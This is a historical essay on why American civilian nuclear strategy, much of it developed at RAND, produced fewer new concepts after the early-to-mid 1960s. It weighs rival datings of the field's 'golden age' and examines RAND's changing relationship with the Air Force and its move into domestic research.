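# Why American nuclear strategy produced fewer new ideas after 1965

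## Who the civilian nuclear strategists were and how they worked

American nuclear strategy is the body of thought on how many nuclear weapons the United States should build, where to keep them, what to aim them at, and how to threaten their use without having to carry out the threat. Most of its basic ideas date from the two decades after 1945, and most came from civilians. Economists, mathematicians and political scientists without military careers began writing on the subject in the late 1940s, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that began as an Air Force project. By the mid-1960s these civilian strategists were producing fewer new ideas. Scholars still disagree about why, but several of their explanations involve a change in the conditions under which the strategists worked.

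### Why nuclear war let civilians in

Before 1945, military officers made strategy, and historians were the only scholars who paid it much attention. The atomic bomb changed this because officers learn their trade mainly from experience, and nobody had fought a nuclear war. Betts (1997) explains in *Should Strategic Studies Survive?* that strategists could learn little from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, since Japan could not retaliate, and that the only other evidence was technical, such as the physics of the bomb and the flight of missiles. An economist deducing from a few assumptions could therefore argue with a general on roughly equal terms. In a dispute over war plans, Alain Enthoven, a young Pentagon analyst in the 1960s, rudely told a general, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." His point about evidence is hard to answer, but it also weakens his own case, because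 no experience could show that his deductions were wrong.

Bernard Brodie made the case for civilian strategists in a 1949 article, "Strategy as a Science". He thought that officers were too absorbed in tactics and equipment to think hard about strategy, and that they fell back on maxims such as "economy of force". His model was economics, because strategy is also about getting the most out of limited means. Where a service chief might use a slogan and ask for a "balanced force", an economist would compare what the next million dollars would buy in bombers and in radar. Civilians could also criticize doctrine at less risk to their careers, since most officers who attack their own service's doctrine wait until they retire. Brodie got much of what he asked for, though Betts adds that the results did not entirely please him.

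Brodie was a political scientist who knew military history well. When he wrote the article, he taught at Yale and was just beginning his association with RAND. Three years earlier he had edited *The Absolute Weapon*, where he argued that the armed forces had until then existed chiefly to win wars and from then on must exist chiefly to avert them. William Kaufmann, also a political scientist, wrote on deterrence at Princeton and RAND and later moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

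According to Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, a collection of Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter's writings, Albert trained in mathematical logic, managed quality control in a wartime factory, and tried to mass-produce prefabricated houses before joining RAND in 1951 as a part-time consultant to its economics division. Prasad and Schneider, in *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*, call him a political scientist. He did not train as one, but he later supervised doctoral students in the University of Chicago's political science department.

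Thomas Schelling was an economist who spent time at RAND and later won a Nobel Prize. He applied game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to threats and bargaining. Herman Kahn worked in RAND's Physics Department on what nuclear explosions do to buildings and people. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, describes how this work led Kahn to believe that a country could survive a nuclear war and even, in some sense, win one. That belief made his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) notorious. Andrew Marshall, an economist, was at RAND almost from the start and in 1973 became the first director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares American forces with those of rivals. He later guessed that RAND never had more than about 25 real strategists at once.

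Their work centred on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation. The United States practised it, for example, by letting Moscow know that American bombers would answer an atomic attack on American cities. Austin Long's history for RAND, *Deterrence—From Cold War to Long War* (2008), cites Kaufmann's 1958 analysis, which splits deterrence into an expressed intention to defend some interest and a demonstrated capability to do so, or at least to make the attacker lose more than it could gain. Kaufmann thought this simple in principle but exceptionally complex in practice.

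### Working at RAND

General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wanted to keep working with the scientists who had helped him win it. Project RAND began in 1946 as a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent corporation in 1948, still funded mostly by the Air Force. The contract was for a "continuing program of scientific study and research" and did not specify particular studies. In essays on its work for the Air Force, RAND (1996) describes the founders' bargain as ready access to every level of the service and as much freedom as possible to choose research goals. RAND's account of its own early days may be biased, but Hounshell, an outside historian, also found that the staff valued their independence and liked to call RAND "a university without students".

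In practice, this gave the strategists time. Wohlstetter's team worked on its first major study for two years before issuing a summary report, and for another year before issuing the final report.

Within two years of its start the project had more than two hundred professionals, including mathematicians, engineers, physicists, chemists, economists and psychologists. They belonged to departments much like a university's, which made it easy to move between the project and academic jobs, but they did much of their research in mixed teams. The strategists were a small part of the project. In the first half of 1949 the Missiles Department received 29 percent of the research budget and Economics received 6 percent.

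Colleagues could be brutal in criticizing each other's work. Prasad and Schneider describe drafts that came back covered in combative comments, and "murder boards" that every new idea had to get past. The acknowledgments in Wohlstetter and Rowen's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959) name more than thirty RAND colleagues as critics and advisers, including Brodie, Kaufmann, Marshall and Schelling.

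RAND's staff also held security clearances and could see data that professors could not. In early 1954 Bruno Augenstein, of the Electronics Department, knew from classified data that hydrogen bombs would be more powerful and more compact than planners had expected. Long-range missiles were then too inaccurate to be very useful, but Augenstein saw that a powerful enough warhead could destroy its target with a near miss, and his report helped to persuade the government to build the missiles. Secrecy also divided RAND's own staff. The Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled nuclear research, became the main funder of RAND's nuclear physicists, and its security rules eventually cut them off from the rest of RAND.

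### Systems analysis and its first failures

RAND's characteristic method was systems analysis, which compared whole alternative forces or policies by cost and effect under uncertainty. An analyst would ask, for example, which combination of bombers, tankers, bases and defences would do the most damage for a given budget, rather than which bomber flew farthest.

RAND's attempt to build a general science of air war began badly. Edwin Paxson led a study of how best to bomb the Soviet Union that compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. The study looked for the most damage per dollar in a single strike, so the answer was a huge fleet of cheap aircraft of Second World War type. Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots who hoped for a more advanced bomber, hated it. The calculation also ignored how little bomb material the country had. RAND's analysts called the trouble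 the "specification problem", meaning that a computer will optimise whatever quantity it is given, but someone has to decide which quantity matters. After a second disappointment, over air defence, RAND gave up on the general science. Charles Hitch, who ran the economics division, steered his staff toward narrower questions.

### The bases study

In 1951 the Air Force asked one of those narrower questions. The Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, was building bases overseas at great expense, and the Air Force wanted advice on how to do it. Hitch offered the job to Wohlstetter, who at first thought it was a dull logistics problem but changed his mind over a weekend.

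The plan for the later 1950s relied on about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers. In peacetime, most of the force would be stationed at 30 bases in the United States. When war began, nearly all the combat-ready medium bombers would fly out to about 70 bases, roughly half for launching attacks and half for refuelling. They had to move because a B-47 could strike only about 1,750 nautical miles away and return, while the home bases were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland.

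In their final report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues judged every possible base by four distances: to the targets, to good entry points through Soviet defences, to the source of supplies, and to the places from which the Soviet Union could attack the base. These criteria conflict. A forward base saves fuel and tankers but is within easy reach of Soviet bombers, and the Soviet Union had possessed the atomic bomb since 1949.

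The team then compared four ways of running the force under Soviet attack. Two had the bombers fight from bases overseas. The other two kept them in the United States, with one refuelling them in the air and the other landing them overseas only to refuel. Where the facts were uncertain, Wohlstetter made the assumption that favoured the existing plan, so that if the plan still did worse, nobody could blame the assumptions.

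Basing the bombers overseas did badly in the comparison because most of them would probably suffer serious damage on the ground. Relying on aerial refuelling alone would make the bases safer but cost so much that the country could afford far less striking power. The best system kept the bombers at home and used the overseas bases for refuelling stops, where an aircraft would spend only a small fraction of its time. The bombers at home would also need earlier radar warning and faster evacuation. This system still used foreign bases, which Wohlstetter called "indispensable" in a later exchange in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*.

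Many officers and Defense Department officials resisted. Prasad and Schneider say that General Curtis LeMay, who led the Strategic Air Command, feared he would have to share control of his bombers once they were based at home, and that Wohlstetter took the case to LeMay's superiors. The team spent months giving briefings. According to the introduction to Zarate and Sokolski's volume, the Air Force had accepted the study's main conclusion by late 1953. Henry Rowen, who was on the team, writes in the same book that the Air Force had accepted the advice and begun to act on it by the end of 1955. The first date may refer to the decision in principle and the second to its execution. The study's share of the credit is less clear than legend suggests, because the 1954 report itself describes the old plan as already changing in response to the growing Soviet stockpile. Hounshell also warns that the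 study's fame has distorted the history of RAND, most of whose work was nothing like it.

### What grew out of it

Wohlstetter claimed in 1968 that "the second-strike theory of deterrence grew out of this empirical study", and that his team had not started from any theory about vulnerable bombers. He was defending his record, but the summary of his team's 1954 report supports him. In it, the team ranks the systems by the striking power they would deliver in a war and treats vulnerability as one factor among several.

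Deterrence became the main subject of the team's next study, finished in 1956. Planners had assumed that a Soviet attack would hit cities and industry, as bombing had in the last war, and so had Brodie in 1946. Wohlstetter's team asked what would happen if a small Soviet force flew in low, avoided the radar and attacked the American bombers instead. Counterforce means targeting an enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear forces, so a raid on the Strategic Air Command's airfields would be counterforce but a raid on Chicago would not. If a raid on the airfields succeeded, the United States would have few of its many nuclear weapons left to retaliate with. The team therefore distinguished a first strike from a second strike. A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and be used to retaliate, such as missiles in underground silos strong enough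 to withstand a near miss.

Wohlstetter took the argument to the public in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", in the January 1959 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that having the bomb does not deter an attack by itself, and that deterrence depends on how an enemy in a crisis compares the risk of attacking with the risk of holding back. A vulnerable American force makes attacking look safer. P. M. S. Blackett, a British critic whose views the article had attacked, replied that Wohlstetter could never have imagined himself giving the order he thought it sane for Soviet leaders to give. No leader had ever faced that decision. Wohlstetter had in mind Pearl Harbor, which Roberta Wohlstetter was studying at RAND. Japan's leaders had gambled on a surprise attack in 1941 because every alternative looked to them like slow defeat.

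Protecting the bombers did not solve the harder problem of extended deterrence, which means deterring attacks on allies as well as on one's own country. The United States had promised to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet army invaded Western Europe. Once Soviet weapons could reach American cities, keeping that promise might be suicidal. Brodie thought such threats seemed unreal, and Paul Kecskemeti, also of RAND, concluded that a commitment to carry them out could not be rational.

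Schelling answered that the threat need not depend on a deliberate choice to carry it out. Soviet leaders might doubt that a president would sacrifice Washington to defend Berlin and still fear that a war over Berlin would get out of control. Long notes in his RAND history that relying on a crisis getting out of hand would trouble many people, including some policymakers.

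## What slowed after 1965, and how the slowdown is dated

The claim that nuclear strategy declined after 1965 could mean that strategists came up with fewer new concepts, that scholars published less serious work, that officials paid less attention to the field, or that the work continued out of public view. These can happen separately. Wohlstetter's second-strike argument, for instance, was three years old when he made it public. In the 1970s the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, published monographs on defence programmes that, according to Betts, influenced policy debates in the capital but were not meant to advance theory.

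Historians disagree about when the field's best years ended, partly because they are measuring different things.

### Rival dates for the golden age

Michael Desch's chapter *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End* reports that 1945 to 1961 is considered the "golden age" of academic national security studies because of the influence that strategists such as Schelling reputedly had. Desch thinks this influence was mostly indirect, since academics seldom wrote doctrine or war plans but shaped how presidents and senior officials thought about using nuclear weapons in a confrontation. The end date is a little puzzling, because civilian analysts gained more direct power in 1961, when Robert McNamara became secretary of defense and brought some of them into the Pentagon. It makes more sense if the golden age refers to influence from outside government.

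Freedman and Michaels (2019), in *New Sources of Strategy*, place the golden age in the decade after January 1954, when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said that the United States would rely on the threat of massive retaliation. In their account, civilians first framed the great policy debates and then influenced the results as advisers or officials. They warn against mythologising the period, because the strategists' approaches and purposes varied more than the legend implies.

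Walt (1991), in *The Renaissance of Security Studies*, dates the golden age from 1955 to 1965, with a decline from the mid-1960s and a recovery from the mid-1970s. The historian Marc Trachtenberg's study *Strategic Thought in America, 1952-1966* covers slightly different years, but any historical study needs an end date, so this one is weak evidence that the ideas stopped in 1966.

Baldwin (1995), in *Security Studies and the End of the Cold War*, accepts that others call 1955–65 the golden age but considers the previous decade the most creative in the field's history. Scholars then asked what security is, how much prosperity or individual freedom is worth giving up for it, and how far a country can achieve it without weapons. After 1955, he argues, they mostly asked how to use one particular set of weapons. Baldwin wanted to fold security studies back into the wider study of international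 politics, so the breadth of the early work suited his case. But he is right that the choice of the most creative period depends on what one counts. The field had narrowed well before 1965 by his standard, but most of the famous books on nuclear concepts had yet to appear in 1955.

### Betts's two cycles

Betts sees two cycles of work on strategy. The first took off with the Korean War, when American defence spending tripled and universities such as Princeton, Columbia, Harvard and MIT ran programmes on strategy. It lasted until the late 1960s. For about a decade after that, he writes, universities did little serious work on military affairs apart from arms control. The second began when the Cold War revived at the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency.

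Arms control is a large exception to the slowdown. Betts says the 1970s produced ample work on the negotiations between Washington and Moscow, and that much of it was a valuable extension of ideas from around 1960, although most of it was technical and paid little attention to history. A count of all nuclear papers from the 1970s would probably show a milder slump than Betts describes. He gives examples rather than a count, so the gap he describes is an expert's judgement about serious work.

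Betts also thinks the two cycles differed in content. The first concerned basic concepts: deterrence, credibility (whether an enemy believes a threat) and stability (whether either side would gain by striking first). In the second, scholars mainly elaborated these concepts and argued over which forces would strengthen or undermine peace. If he is right, publishing recovered in the second cycle without a similar recovery in new basic concepts.

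Walt dates the recovery several years earlier than Betts does, because he looks at the end of the Vietnam War, the Ford Foundation's decision to sponsor university centres, and the founding of the journal *International Security* in 1976. Walt (2026) recalls in *International Security at Fifty Years* that the founders hoped the journal would help revitalise academic study of the subject, so at least some people in the field thought at the time that it needed reviving. Baldwin describes a longer decline than either, lasting about fifteen years from 1965.

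### The main works, 1946 to 1985

The table below covers works that Betts, Walt, or Freedman and Michaels discuss, along with RAND's early studies. "New" means the work brought a concept or method into the debate about strategy, and "elaborated" means it developed, applied or tested an existing one. Several labels are debatable.

| Year | Work | Main contribution | New or elaborated |
|---|---|---|---|
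| 1946 | Brodie (editor), *The Absolute Weapon* | Averting war as the main purpose of armed forces | New |
| 1954–56 | Wohlstetter's team, two RAND studies | Vulnerable bombers; first and second strikes | New |
| 1956 | Kaufmann (editor), *Military Policy and National Security* | What makes a deterrent threat credible | New |
| 1957 | Osgood, *Limited War*; Kissinger, *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* | War for limited aims in the nuclear age | New |
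| 1959 | Wohlstetter, "The Delicate Balance of Terror" | Public version of the 1956 argument | Elaborated |
| 1959 | Brodie, *Strategy in the Missile Age* | Deterrence set against the history of air power | Elaborated |
| 1960 | Schelling, *The Strategy of Conflict* | Threats as bargaining; risks that neither side fully controls | New |
| 1960 | Kahn, *On Thermonuclear War* | Three types of deterrence, by what the threat protects | New |
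| 1961 | Snyder, *Deterrence and Defense* | Deterring by blocking an attack or by punishing it | New |
| 1961 | Schelling and Halperin, *Strategy and Arms Control* | Arms control as a common interest of enemies | New |
| 1962 | Roberta Wohlstetter, *Pearl Harbor* | Why governments miss warnings among irrelevant signals | New |
| 1965 | Kahn, *On Escalation* | A ladder of steps from crisis to all-out war | Elaborated |
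| 1966 | Schelling, *Arms and Influence* | Violence as bargaining; threats meant to make an enemy act | Both |
| 1971 | Allison, *Essence of Decision* | Organisations and bureaucratic bargaining behind government decisions | New |
| 1974 | George and Smoke, *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* | Historical cases in which deterrence failed | Both |
| 1976 | Steinbruner, "Beyond Rational Deterrence" | Organisations and command systems in place of one rational decision-maker | New |
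| 1978 | Jervis, "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" | How the advantage of attack or defence affects the chance of war | New |
| 1979 | Jervis, "Deterrence Theory Revisited" | Review of deterrence theory's faults | Elaborated |
| 1981 | Mandelbaum, *The Nuclear Revolution* | Return to the basic questions of the 1940s and 1950s | Elaborated |
| 1983 | Mearsheimer, *Conventional Deterrence* | Deterrence with non-nuclear forces | Elaborated |
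| 1983 | Rosenberg, "The Origins of Overkill" | Archival history of nuclear planning | Elaborated |
| 1985 | Blair, *Strategic Command and Control* | Detailed evidence on how command systems could fail | Elaborated |

Nine of the eleven entries up to 1962 are new. From 1963 to 1970 the only candidate is *Arms and Influence*. On this evidence, new concepts became rarer around 1962, earlier than any of the usual end dates except Desch's. With so few entries, moving two or three books would change this result. But if the early date holds, it weakens explanations that start with the Vietnam War, which the United States escalated only in 1965.

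### The awkward cases after 1965

*Arms and Influence* appeared in the year Trachtenberg's study ends. Freedman and Michaels describe it as a less technical presentation of the ideas in *The Strategy of Conflict*, itself a collection of earlier essays. That description fits much of the book, but Schelling also used it to distinguish deterrence from what he called "compellence", a threat meant to make an opponent do something rather than refrain from it. Scholars still use the distinction, so the book seems to be more than a popularisation.

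Alexander George and Richard Smoke addressed the early theory's weakest point, its lack of evidence. They studied American attempts at deterrence, asking the same questions about each case so that they could use historical detail to test general claims. George and his associates later refined this method under the name "structured, focused comparison". Freedman and Michaels, in *The McNamara Legacy*, call George and Smoke's book the most important of its kind. Walt points out that such studies often produced modest generalisations that held only under certain conditions, rather than a powerful general theory. That may be why accounts of the golden age's end give the book less weight than its quality deserves.

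One claim from this period did challenge the earlier writers. In 1972 Benjamin Lambeth reviewed several crises and concluded that the issue at stake, rather than nuclear superiority, determined which side prevailed. Jervis (1979), *Deterrence Theory Revisited*, identifies the same point as a theme of recent work, which stressed how much each side cared about the issue itself. Jervis still considered deterrence theory the most important American theory of international relations, but he complained that its limits were unclear, that it did not explain how to change an adversary's motives, and that it ignored rewards.

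John Steinbruner's article is the hardest to fit into Betts's scheme. The early strategists assumed that nuclear forces would do what national leaders ordered. Steinbruner and later writers, especially Bruce Blair, asked whether command systems could work that way in practice. Betts himself says that this research "utterly confounded" much of the accepted logic of nuclear stability. The research was much more than a variation on earlier ideas, even though it was empirical and still about deterrence.

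Walt mentions several books, including Allison's, that applied organisation theory to national security between 1968 and 1976. He does not think they ended the decline, because they dealt with how governments buy weapons and carry out decisions rather than with strategy, force requirements or the likelihood of war. A reader who defined the field more broadly could call the same years productive.

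Perhaps the kind of idea changed as much as the number. Before 1962 strategists mostly proposed ways to make threats and to protect the forces behind them. In the 1970s scholars more often asked whether governments behaved as those proposals assumed. The older ideas themselves kept their influence on policy, so a decline in that sense is hard to find in the early 1970s. According to Freedman and Michaels, a set of propositions from McNamara's years had become embedded in American thinking by the time Richard Nixon took office in 1969, and critics in the 1970s qualified them but never quite got rid of them.

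### How crowded the field looked in 1966

In May 1966, *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute, published a survey of the public debate on nuclear weapons. McNamara had told Congress that the debate ran between people who thought the country had far too many weapons and people who wanted a full first-strike force. The survey covered "an enormous, new body of literature" and disputed McNamara's boundaries for the debate.

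The author arranged the writers around a nearly closed circle because the two extremes both offered only all-or-nothing choices. The eight schools of thought ran from pacifists who would disarm at once to advocates of preventive nuclear war, although the last school had no prominent spokesman. Between them were people from very different professions. Charles Osgood, a psychologist, wanted the United States to make concessions on its own and expected Moscow to reciprocate. Seymour Melman of Columbia University multiplied the deaths per kiloton at Hiroshima by the size of the American arsenal and called for cutting the defence budget by two-fifths. General Thomas Power, who had recently retired as head of the Strategic Air Command, thought any agreement with Communists was meaningless.

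Wohlstetter and Brodie were both classed in the extended deterrence school, but they disagreed about how to defend Europe. Wohlstetter wanted to rely more on conventional (non-nuclear) forces. Brodie had complained in 1963 of a "galloping consensus" on that point, and was grouped with the writers who saw more use for small nuclear weapons. Their disagreement fits Freedman and Michaels's warning about homogeneity.

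The survey contains no hint of a slump. In October of the same year *World Politics* published an article called "The Emerging Field of National Security". But a crowded debate shows that many people were writing, and is only weak evidence of new concepts. The survey's author sorted the schools partly by Kahn's three types of deterrence, which were already standard categories, and the schools disagreed mostly over which weapons to buy and what to do about the Soviet Union. The mood changed quickly. In July 1968 the same journal published an article by Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, who thought the strategists' professional standing was insecure because people disputed whether their central question was legitimate.

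### What a list of published works misses

Nobody can tell from the open literature whether classified theorising slowed too. A list like the one above omits secret studies until they are declassified, and some may never have been released. Walt writes that the students whom Wohlstetter and Kaufmann trained were more likely to become consultants or officials than professors, and much of what such people wrote was presumably not for publication.

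The open literature was also a poor guide to official strategy. Mainstream theorists and political leaders had rejected counterforce targeting as destabilising. Around 1980, Betts reports, scholars learned from declassified documents and interviews with officials that the military had never abandoned it in the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the secret American plan for nuclear war. Earlier judgements about how far the strategists had influenced policy therefore rested partly on officials' public statements.

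The evidence for a slowdown depends partly on who chose the canon and which works later scholars used. Baldwin complains that two 1991 surveys of the field, including Walt's, hardly mention major figures who wrote before 1955, such as Arnold Wolfers and William Fox. A list that relies on Walt's references adopts his idea of the field. Walt and Betts both belonged to the generation that rebuilt security studies, and each cites his own books as part of the revival. They may still be right about the gap, but scholars who arrived after a slump have some reason to remember it as deep. Historians remember *The Strategy of Conflict* because so many people built on it, and they would miss an equally original paper from 1968 that nobody took up.

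## RAND's quarrel with the Air Force and its move into domestic research

One natural explanation for the slowdown is that RAND changed. Prasad and Schneider argue that RAND declined when it went from one generous sponsor to many demanding ones, and that its later move into domestic policy weakened it further. Their argument covers RAND's science as much as its strategy, and their dates and figures need to be sorted out before it can explain anything about nuclear theory.

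### What the Air Force paid for

The Air Force's instructions to RAND were broad enough to cover almost any question about nuclear war. The statement of work, written by General LeMay's office in 1946 and quoted in a RAND briefing from the mid-1950s, asked for "preferred methods, techniques, and instrumentalities" of air warfare. Both sides took "preferred" in the economist's sense, meaning the cheapest way to do a given job or the most capability for a given budget.

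The Air Force still monitored the work. By the time of the briefing, a group of senior officers was meeting RAND's managers twice a year to discuss the research programme, and Air Force headquarters had sent a list of long-range problems. RAND was already studying most of them or planned to. Its managers took this as a sign that the two sides agreed about what mattered, though they had good reason to stress agreement with their sponsor. When the Air Force wanted research on logistics, RAND said it had almost no competence in the subject and recommended another organisation, but it set up a logistics programme after the Air Force insisted.

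Prasad and Schneider treat 37 percent of RAND's work in the 1950s as capacity for its own agenda. This is the share left after Air Force contracts, at 56 percent, and work for other sponsors, at 7 percent, figures they take from Bruce Smith's 1966 book on RAND. They also say that RAND used the profits from its contracts to fund basic research.

This is hard to believe. If contracts covered 63 percent of the work and profits paid for the other 37, RAND would have needed a profit of about 59 cents on every dollar it spent on contract work. The mid-1950s briefing says only that contract earnings paid for most of "some related private research". It seems more likely that much of the 37 percent was work that RAND's staff chose and the Air Force paid for under the broad contract.

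Frank Stanton, the president of the CBS broadcasting network, became a RAND trustee in 1957 and chaired the board from 1961 to 1967, according to an oral history published by Columbia University Libraries (2006). He said in the interview that RAND generally discussed its ideas for studies with the Air Force, and he could not recall the Air Force refusing one.

Stanton pleaded with the Pentagon for a little extra money on each job. He wanted RAND to be able to pay for studies without having to clear them, and to build a reserve that could run it for a full year if Congress or the Air Force cut it off. With so many bright people in one place, he thought it inevitable that "somebody's going to do something that's going to offend the military". In the same Columbia University Libraries interview, he also recalled that the Air Force was often delighted by the studies RAND did on its own account.

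If most of RAND's freedom came from the Air Force contract, that freedom depended on the Air Force's goodwill. The reserve Stanton describes would have been a safer source, but he says it was small.

### Advice the Air Force did not want

RAND lost some of that Air Force goodwill because of its strategists' own work. LeMay had already fought the bases study. The Air Force later commissioned RAND to study Polaris, the Navy's programme for launching nuclear missiles from submarines, hoping to show that its own bombers were better. RAND's analysts concluded that Polaris was better. This was predictable from Wohlstetter's argument, since a submarine hidden at sea is much harder to destroy in a first strike than a bomber on a known airfield. In 1959 another RAND study challenged the B-70, a supersonic bomber that the Air Force badly wanted.

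That year the Air Force froze RAND's budget. Prasad and Schneider presume the disputes were part of the reason, but they point out that the Air Force's own budget had been falling since 1955. Either could explain the freeze, and they cite no evidence that would distinguish between the two explanations.

RAND found other customers, including the Atomic Energy Commission, NASA, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, two offices that reported to the secretary of defense, the National Institutes of Health and the Ford Foundation. The Air Force's share of RAND's outside funding fell from 95 percent at the start to 68 percent in 1959. The 56 percent figure is the Air Force's share of all RAND's work, including work that RAND chose for itself. Since 63 percent of the work had a sponsor, the Air Force accounted for 89 percent of sponsored work, which is a believable average for the 1950s.

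The freeze, however, probably only sped up a move to new clients that RAND had already begun. If the Air Force's share was already down to 68 percent in the year of the freeze, much of the shift must have happened earlier. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, had been paying for most of RAND's nuclear physics since the early 1950s.

The new contracts were more trouble than the Air Force contract, under which department heads received a budget and spent it as they saw fit. The newer clients had different standards and varied in how much they would tolerate RAND's loose style. Each contract took effort to start, managers found it harder to schedule people's time, and administration grew. Prasad and Schneider give no figures for these changes, but a study as slow as Wohlstetter's would probably have fit badly into such a system.

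### The *Strategic Surrender* affair

RAND also learned that its work on strategy could get it into trouble with politicians. In 1958 it published *Strategic Surrender*, a study by Paul Kecskemeti of the conditions under which countries had surrendered. Senators who wanted to run for president, such as Stuart Symington of Missouri, used it to argue that the Eisenhower administration was weak on defence. The Senate then voted 88 to 2 to forbid the use of federal money for studying an American surrender.

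Prasad and Schneider think the affair made RAND's managers weigh domestic politics before they released research. That would have hurt the strategists in particular, because strategy includes the question of how a nuclear war might end, and one possible ending is surrender. But the affair did not silence them. Two years later Kahn published *On Thermonuclear War*, which was far more shocking.

Perhaps the managers' caution affected where people published more than what they wrote. Hounshell notes that Kahn's book was not an official RAND product, although parts of it had appeared earlier as RAND papers. In a 1958 paper on shelters that Hounshell found, Kahn implied that one of RAND's managers was unhappy about the paper circulating outside the Air Force, and that a colleague thought it "undesirable". Carl Builder, a long-serving RAND analyst, writes in RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a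 volume of anniversary essays, that people with new ideas had to get past sceptical colleagues and a nervous management before they could argue with the Air Force.

### RAND wins an argument in 1962

In the early 1960s Congress pressed the Air Force to spend less on consultants, and Eugene Zuckert, the secretary of the Air Force, tried to tighten control over RAND. RAND's president, Franklin Collbohm, was an engineer from Douglas Aircraft who had helped plan Project RAND in 1945 and had run it ever since. He told the Air Force that it could either give RAND what it wanted or close RAND down immediately. Zuckert's deputy, Max Golden, reported in April 1962 that he had accepted the old terms "with a gun at our head".

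This is hard to reconcile with the idea that by 1959 the Air Force had forced RAND to submit by cutting its funding. RAND could still set its own terms because the Air Force depended on it, but a sponsor that gives in for that reason is likely to look for alternatives.

Hounshell, drawing on David Jardini's 1996 dissertation about RAND's diversification, traces RAND's lasting break with the Air Force to the defense secretary's office under Robert McNamara. McNamara had hired a number of RAND researchers, and his office paid for a growing amount of RAND research, which often contradicted the Air Force. In the Air Force's view, the organisation it had created was now supplying arguments to its main opponent in budget fights. The Air Force decided to develop much of its own systems analysis, largely independently of RAND.

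"Break" may be too strong a word, though. Builder says the relationship "was tested but never broken". His account appears in a volume celebrating the partnership, which is likely to play down the damage, but the Air Force contract did continue, under the new name Project AIR FORCE from 1976.

### The vote of July 1966

As the Air Force learned to manage without RAND, civilian agencies became interested in its work. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered nearly all executive agencies to adopt the planning-programming-budgeting system, a method from RAND and McNamara's Pentagon in which officials compare the cost of different ways to reach a stated goal. The same year Henry Loomis, a federal education official, asked RAND to study teaching techniques. Collbohm declined because he wanted RAND to stick to military analysis.

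The trustees disagreed with him. Stanton said in the Columbia University Libraries interview that as chairman he wanted at least half of RAND's income to come from non-military projects. He wanted to see its skills applied to civilian problems, and he also wanted some protection against the Air Force. His memory for detail was poor, though. He described RAND during his chairmanship as moving away from total dependence on the Air Force, but a third of its money already came from other sources two years before he became chairman. He also could not remember which aircraft company had first housed it. He is probably more reliable about his aims than about RAND's finances.

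The idea was not new. The Ford Foundation had given RAND an interest-free loan when RAND became independent in 1948. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*, the foundation enlarged the loan in 1952 so that RAND could take up new subjects, including social problems.

On 14 July 1966 the trustees voted to end RAND's exclusively military focus. The date comes from a summary of Jardini's project on Grantome, a database of research grants. Collbohm announced his retirement that year. Prasad and Schneider say that the board pushed him out, which is plausible given his refusal of the education work, though Time magazine reported an ordinary retirement.

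His successor, Henry Rowen, was a veteran of the bases study who had spent more than five years in Washington, first at the Defense Department and then at the Bureau of the Budget. Rowen led RAND's move into domestic work. He told *Time* that public policy badly needed better analysis and that RAND could provide it, but he insisted that RAND would remain a key part of defence planning.

### RAND in New York

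Before leaving the Bureau of the Budget, Rowen thought he had secured for RAND the job of running the Urban Institute, a research centre on domestic policy that the Johnson administration was setting up. But Joseph Califano, Johnson's head of domestic policy, shut RAND out, apparently without Rowen's knowledge. The institute still copied RAND's model, and a RAND veteran ran it for a long time. In 1968 RAND formed the New York City-RAND Institute with the backing of the mayor, John Lindsay, who hoped to bring McNamara's style of management to the city's agencies.

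The city was a harder client than the Air Force. Lindsay asked RAND to help improve the police department, which was then caught up in corruption and brutality scandals. RAND's researchers found that when officers were charged with committing a crime or abusing a citizen, fewer than 5 percent of cases ended in anything worse than a reprimand. Someone leaked the findings to *The New York Times*, the police came to see RAND as the mayor's mouthpiece, and pressure from their unions forced RAND to retract its proposals. Prasad and Schneider believe this episode, together with the surrender affair, made RAND more cautious about what it published.

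By 1972, Rowen's last year as president, almost half of RAND's projects concerned social science. It had also opened a graduate school in 1970.

The various percentages are easy to confuse because they measure different things.

| Period | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 56% Air Force, 7% other sponsors | Share of RAND's work | Prasad and Schneider |
| RAND's start to 1959 | 95% falling to 68% | Air Force share of outside funding | Prasad and Schneider |
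| 1966 | 95% | Share of staff effort spent on military research | Time |
| 1972 | Almost half | Share of projects related to social science | Prasad and Schneider |
| Late 1970s | About half | Domestic share of research spending | Hounshell |
| 1980s | Up to about 80% | National security share of the budget | Hounshell |

The 1972 figure is based on the number of projects rather than on money, as Hounshell's figure for the late 1970s is. Both can be right if domestic projects were smaller on average than defence projects, or if some of the social science was done for the military.

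### Did the new work displace the old?

A third of RAND's outside money came from sponsors other than the Air Force in 1959, but the table shows that 95 percent of its staff's effort still went into military research in 1966. RAND had found new clients well before it changed its subjects, and many of those clients wanted defence work too. Domestic research took up at most a twentieth of RAND's effort when the trustees voted, so it cannot have crowded out nuclear theory before then, and new concepts seem to have already become rare around 1962.

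The timing of RAND's move into domestic research fits the decline of other fields better than that of nuclear strategy. RAND's output in applied mathematics dwindled from the 1970s and eventually stopped, as did its work in physics, chemistry and astronomy. Prasad and Schneider argue that the new policy research crowded out the science, and the dates are at least consistent with that.

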